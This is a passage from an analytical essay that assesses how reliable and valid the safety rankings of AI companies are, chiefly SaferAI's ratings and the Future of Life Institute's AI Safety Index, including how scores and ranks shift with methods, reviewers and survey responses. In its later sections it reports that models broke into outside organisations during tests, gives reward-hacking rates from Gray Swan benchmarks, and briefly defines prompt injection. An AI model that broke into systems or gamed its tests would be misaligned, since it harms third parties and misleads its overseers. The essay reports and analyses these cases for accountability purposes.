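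SaferAI is far more open about its reasoning, since it publishes a quotation and an explanation for every score, but it doesn't report an agreement statistic. Its final scores can't be used to calculate one, because they came from a joint review in which, Stelling and colleagues write, the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". This probably improved the scores, but it also removed the disagreements that a reliability test measures. Reviewers who have seen someone else's score may also stay close to it.

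A second researcher could score a random sample of, say, 100 of the 780 items without seeing the first researcher's answers. Krippendorff's alpha would be a suitable measure of their agreement too, as would a weighted kappa, a similar statistic for two assessors. Either should treat scores of 0% and 90% as a much worse disagreement than scores of 25% and 50%.

This test is particularly worthwhile because one researcher initially scored governance and another scored the other three dimensions. If the governance scorer used more of the scale, differences between companies would look larger in governance than elsewhere. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points in governance and trails by 10 points in total across the other three dimensions. If the governance scores were spread out 40% more than the other scorer would have spread them, that alone would account for Anthropic's whole lead. The later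 reviews may have corrected any such difference, but readers cannot check.

Comparing the two versions of SaferAI's paper is a rough substitute for a repeat test. From the first version to the second, OpenAI's governance score fell from 39% to 35%, while its score for analysis and evaluation rose from 25% to 28%. In the latter category, Meta fell from 30% to 27% and Google DeepMind rose from 18% to 21%. Those last two changes narrowed Meta's overall lead over Google DeepMind by 1.5 points, and the remaining lead is one point. Some of the revisions may correct errors or respond to updated frameworks, so they don't measure inconsistency alone, but they show that a one-point lead is too small to rely on.

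### Changes over time

Both organisations have changed their methods, which makes year-to-year comparisons less reliable. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted other publications as well as frameworks, but it now counts only frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some companies would score higher if the other publications still counted. A company that publishes a lot of research but makes few firm promises could therefore drop several places without doing anything differently.

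This may be what happened to Google DeepMind, which was second in SaferAI's first ratings and had fallen behind OpenAI by July 2025. OpenAI may also have improved its framework in the meantime. The published totals don't show how much each effect contributed to the change in rank.

SaferAI could separate the effect of its new method from changes in the companies' frameworks by scoring the 2024 frameworks with the new rubric. Suppose a company scored 40% in the first year under the old method and 30% in the second year under the new one. If its first-year framework scores 26% under the new method, the 10-point drop would be due to the change of method, which lowered the score by 14 points, while improvements to the framework raised it by 4.

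The Index has changed more gradually. Its first edition, in 2024, had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The December 2025 edition had 35 and the July 2026 edition had 37. Google DeepMind came second in the first edition with 1.55, ahead of OpenAI. By July 2025, OpenAI had passed it, scoring 2.10 to Google DeepMind's 1.76 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

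Anthropic's overall score rose from 2.13 in the first edition to 2.64 in the second and has barely changed since. About three quarters of the increase between the first edition and the December 2025 edition comes from one domain. Anthropic's grade there rose from a D+ for "Transparency & Communication" to an A- for "Information Sharing", a difference of 2.4 grade points that adds 0.40 to the overall score. Anthropic may well have become more open during that year, but the domain had a new name and the Index had fewer indicators, so the two grades may not measure the same thing.

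The Future of Life Institute's panel also changed, from eight reviewers in December 2025 to seven in July 2026. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, and Robert Trager joined. If the two who left had graded half a point higher than the other six, and everyone had graded every domain, their departure alone would have lowered every company's score by about 0.12. That is more than the declines of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud between the two editions.

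Changes in the panel's strictness affect all companies in the same direction, so they should change ranks less than scores. The ranks still changed, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between December 2025 and July 2026 for the eight companies in both editions. That is not much higher than the correlation between the Index and SaferAI's ratings. The top three kept their places. Only the other five changed order, and their December scores, all between 0.98 and 1.17, were so close that small changes could reorder them. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, for example, but its 0.52-point drop in score is better evidence of a real decline than its drop in rank.

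## Whether a high score means safer conduct

A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and agreement between assessors doesn't guarantee that. Seven reviewers could give a company identical grades while all judging how well it writes policies rather than how safely it acts. The organisations behind the rankings admit they can't rule this out.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. The Index leaves out some important practices because companies disclose too little about them. For example, companies rarely report what they spend on protecting their models' weights from theft, so the Index instead covers how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. The institute adds that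 it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on what it can document.

SaferAI's ratings depend even more on documents, because they use only companies' frameworks as evidence. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies that disclose little and overrate those that promise much, and say that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits. They argue that the criteria cover practices that companies ought to document publicly. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a good defence of the score as a judgement of the document, but the score applies to the company's conduct only as far as the company follows the document.

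### Promises and practice

xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the report in which developers usually publish them. Stelling and colleagues also found that a draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. An assessor who reads only the final framework can take points off for the missing thresholds, but has no way to count the fact that a model had passed them.

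Companies can also change their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it replaced binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone.

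Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks nevertheless rose, from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 scorecard to a B- in July 2026. Reviewers criticised the retreat but praised the framework's detailed definitions and risk tiers and its provision for outside reviews of risk reports. The change in the panel may also have contributed. The criticism and the praise can both be right, but anyone who used the grade to predict whether Anthropic would pause would have been misled.

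It is less clear that dropping the pledge made Anthropic's conduct less safe, because the text can't show whether the company would ever have paused alone. If the old pledge would have held it back, the risk has increased, but otherwise the new text describes the same conduct more honestly.

Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. But the case also shows how narrow a commitment can be. When an interviewer asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision.

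Companies' whistleblowing policies also look better than their practice. In the Index survey, Meta said its policy explicitly covers all five listed kinds of concern, including pressure to suppress safety concerns. Reviewers thought the policy reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They found similar mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. Index staff also collect press reports, which gives the Index an advantage over a rubric that covers only frameworks, but only for misconduct that journalists have discovered.

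### Voluntary commitments

In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had done to meet them, and scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. A ranking that gave credit only for signing would have given both companies the same score.

The study can't fully separate inaction from silence either. Nobody created a mechanism to monitor the commitments, and more than two years later the public evidence still left it highly uncertain what companies had done to fulfil them. Apple, for example, may have done little or just published little. The commitments were also often too vague to show what a company had to do. A promise to prioritise safety research is nearly impossible to break, whereas a promise to publish test results within 30 days of each release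 would be easy to check. The researchers recommend commitments that the public can verify, and say that a 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse adopted some of their recommendations.

The promise companies made at the Seoul summit is easier to check because it required them to publish a document. Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that published a safety framework and six that promised one but did not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Checking that the twelve follow their frameworks is much harder. In the Index survey, Anthropic and Meta reported that they fully implemented most of the measures in theirs, while the Future of Life Institute lists implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed this. A company that promises less can also finish sooner, so a fully implemented weak framework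 may protect people less than a partly implemented strong one.

### How silence lowers a score

Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 Index answered its survey. A company that doesn't answer can lose points in two ways. The first is direct, because answering is one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing. If reviewers weight the ten equally, getting an F instead of an A+ on that indicator lowers the overall score by 4.3 / (10 × 6), or about 0.07 points.

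The second is that reviewers have less evidence. Nearly half of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing, and others cover outside testing and the company's internal use of models. Reviewers can't give a company credit for protecting its whistleblowers well if it neither publishes its policy nor answers the survey. If the company loses one full grade in Governance & Accountability and another in Risk Assessment as a result, its overall score falls by 0.33, nearly five times the direct effect.

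Two companies changed their behaviour between the last two editions, which allows a rough test. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reports that in December 2025, Meta was the only one of the five American companies that had not responded. By July, Meta had started responding and xAI had stopped.

| Company | Answered for December 2025 | Answered for July 2026 | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
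| Meta | No | Yes | +0.22 |
| xAI | Yes | No | −0.52 |
| Six others, on average | Same in both editions | Same in both editions | −0.17 |

Compared with the other six companies, Meta gained 0.39 points and xAI lost 0.35. The similar size of these changes suggests that answering the survey may raise a company's score by a third of a point or more. xAI's domain grades support this, since about three quarters of the total drop in its letter grades came from Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, where it fell by a full grade each. The scandal over sexual images made with Grok is a less likely explanation for xAI's drop, since the company already had an F for Current Harms in December.

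Two companies are far too few to measure the effect. DeepSeek answered neither survey, and its score fell by 0.55, more than xAI's did. Meta also published a more detailed framework and ran more tests, so it may have earned its higher score.

There is a case for penalising silence. A company with good practices can usually describe them at little cost, so a refusal is some evidence that it has none to describe. Suppose half of all companies have good practices, and that 80% of these answer the survey, compared with 30% of the others. The chance that a silent company has good practices is then:

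```
(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 22%
```

In this example, silence lowers the estimated chance that a company is good from 50% to 22%, so some silent companies are still good. A company might also refuse to answer because its lawyers are cautious or because it objects to the institute's campaigns.

Leaving companies that don't answer out of the ranking would be worse, because it would reward them for withholding information. Publishing a range of possible scores would be better. If a company earned 2.0 in three domains and reviewers had no evidence about the other three, its score could be anywhere from 1.0, if it deserved an F in all three, to 3.15, if it deserved an A+ in all three. The company could raise the bottom of its range by answering.

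### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Meta and Google later reported similar cases. These companies hold the top four places in the July Index.

The number of incidents a company discloses depends on much more than how careful it is, so incident counts alone don't show that the ranking is backwards. In this invented example, a single test by Company B is ten times as likely to cause a break-in as one by Company A.

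```
tests × chance of a break-in per test × share noticed × share disclosed

Company A:  10,000 × 1/5,000 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.8 disclosed break-ins
Company B:     500 × 1/500   × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 disclosed break-ins
```

Company A discloses nine times as many break-ins. It runs more tests, notices more of what its models do and publishes what it finds. A safety ranking should reward all three. Capability also affects the number of break-ins, since a weak model can't break into anything, however carelessly its developer tests it.

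The four companies that reported break-ins are among the five that answered the Index survey. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. Companies that are used to sharing information will probably disclose more incidents, even if they don't have more of them. This doesn't excuse the break-ins, and disclosure isn't always a sign of openness, because the victim may notice the attack and publish first.

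The incidents don't confirm the ranking either. Nobody has published the number of tests each company ran or how closely it watched them, so outsiders can't calculate incident rates. The Index's evidence also ends on 3 June, before the disclosures, and reviewers can't grade what a company has not yet discovered or reported.

The break-ins are more informative about the absolute grades. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI scored above a D+ for Existential Safety, the domain that covers how companies monitor and control models they use internally. Someone who believed those grades would expect serious failures of control like these at both companies. The break-ins are much harder to reconcile with the view that first place is a sign that a company is safe.

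Reviewers for the next edition will have to decide how to treat companies that report their own failures. They could lower a company's grade for Current Harms because of a break-in and raise its grade for Information Sharing because it reported the break-in. If the first effect is larger, the Index will give companies a reason not to report failures.

Mandatory reporting would make the companies easier to compare. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. But the definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make catastrophe more likely. A break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. OpenAI told the Index survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, yet it disclosed one in July. A ranking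 based only on written policies would not have counted that disclosure.

### Testing the models directly

Assessors can avoid some of these problems by giving every company's model the same test. The research non-profit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) that safeguards varied widely in strength between the models of four leading developers.

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's best model did this 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for a model from xAI and 62.8% for one from Google DeepMind.

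This matches the top of the Index, where Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second, but not the lower ranks, where Google DeepMind is well ahead of xAI. However, the Google model in that comparison was Gemini 3.8 Flash, not one of the company's newest flagships. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on a benchmark for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the AI reads. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind.

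The order of the companies therefore depends on which behaviour the test measures. Some of the models are also newer than those in the July Index, so the comparison is only a rough check on its grades. Such tests can't replace a ranking of practices, because they don't show whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a release or whether employees can safely report problems. They are most useful for checking a specific claim. If a company says its safeguards are strong and an outside tester gets past them easily, the tester's result should count for more than the company's claim.

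Audits could test claims about governance. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. If auditors report how often companies follow their own frameworks, researchers could compare those results with earlier scores from SaferAI and the Index. This would test the scores' validity much better than counting incidents, although with about ten companies, only a strong relationship could be distinguished from chance.

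### The rankers' own interests

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, also campaigns on AI policy. Its website lists the Index among its recent projects, next to campaigns such as "Protect What's Human". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Kulp that he wants a regulator that would make companies convince experts their models are safe before selling them.

An organisation that wants stricter regulation benefits much more from poor grades across the whole industry than from putting one company ahead of another. The institute's interests are therefore a better reason to question Anthropic's C+ than its first place.

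The institute's campaigns do affect the companies' ranking through one indicator. The Index considers endorsement of a statement that the institute recruited public figures to sign in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive has signed it, as have a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of those three companies' leaders have.

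With equal weights, this indicator is worth up to 0.07 points, the same as answering the survey. Z.ai finished fifth by 0.01, so the signature may have decided its place, depending on how reviewers weighted it. The institute argues that endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. But Z.ai has no published safety framework, and its chief executive's signature is evidence of his views, not of the company's conduct. A company could also have excellent safeguards and oppose the ban. Reporting the endorsement separately from the score would be better.

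The main protection against bias is that outside reviewers give the grades and the institute publishes the evidence they used. The institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Axios points out that several of them, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, have significant concerns about advanced AI. Such concerns are not a conflict of interest, and people who study a danger often worry about it. Still, the institute chose both the reviewers and the indicators, and a panel that doubted the risk of extinction might have graded companies very differently on Existential Safety. Adding two or three sceptics and publishing their average separately would show how much the choice of reviewers affects the grades.

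SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest, since it helped write the framework of G42, which it ranks third. It discloses this and publishes its reasoning. A sceptical reader should look first at governance, where G42 scored 38%, behind only Anthropic. Without that dimension, G42 would average about 20% and drop to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Publishing the reasoning limits bias only if someone checks it, and somebody with no connection to SaferAI could rescore G42's governance criteria fairly quickly.

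Organisations that test models have interests too. Gray Swan developed some of its benchmarks with Nvidia, though it says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. The results in this case are somewhat reassuring, because an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time.

### Whether companies respond

Stelling and colleagues expect public assessments to improve practice. A company's reputation affects whom it can hire and how regulators treat it, and an assessment can show a company what its competitors do better. They also recognise that a company might make strong promises mainly to improve its reputation.

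There is reasonable evidence that companies pay attention. In the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called five companies' participation in the December survey a win for transparency. Tegmark told Axios in July that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and that more than half of them had answered, though few had been interested at first. However, five companies answered in both editions, while the number assessed rose from eight to nine. Tegmark also has an interest in saying his project works, and none of the companies has publicly confirmed the impact he described.

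In the interview with Kulp, his example of an improvement was that Google had become more transparent about its whistleblowing policy. This disclosure may help employees who didn't know their rights, but it doesn't show that Google treats whistleblowers any better, and the reviewers in July still cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

Changes to the frameworks are hard to attribute to rankings. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published more detailed frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States, so the laws may explain the extra detail. All of them except xAI also retreated from their pause pledges while both organisations were grading them, which suggests that poor grades do little to deter companies from retreating from promises that become hard to keep.

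Rankings and laws can also give companies opposite incentives. SaferAI gives more points for "we will" than for "we may consider", but under California's law a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. A firm promise therefore earns a better score but creates a legal risk that a vague one avoids. Companies that care more about the fine than the score will commit to less in writing, even if they do just as much safety work.

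The Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't show a lasting effect either, because its companies and questions have changed too much between editions. Exame reports that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice tend to score slightly higher. The Code may have made them more open, or they may have been more open already and so more willing to sign. The researchers think laws requiring disclosure could change this.

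Some companies reject the standard. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose business customers can build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that a few companies should not decide in secret what is safe for everyone else. This is a reasonable argument about who should control AI, but it relies on customers adding the controls. By contrast, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says in iAfrica's report that a business running an open model itself needs to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. Gray Swan found that open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

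Other sectors have used public grades for longer, with mixed results. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the case with better data and found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness. So higher scores were not enough to show that people were safer, even though inspectors had visited the kitchens.

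Heart surgery is a clearer warning, because providers found a way to look better without giving better care. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that the reports led providers to favour healthier patients, and that results got worse for sicker ones. AI companies can more easily raise their scores without acting more safely, because most of the evidence in their rankings consists of documents they write.
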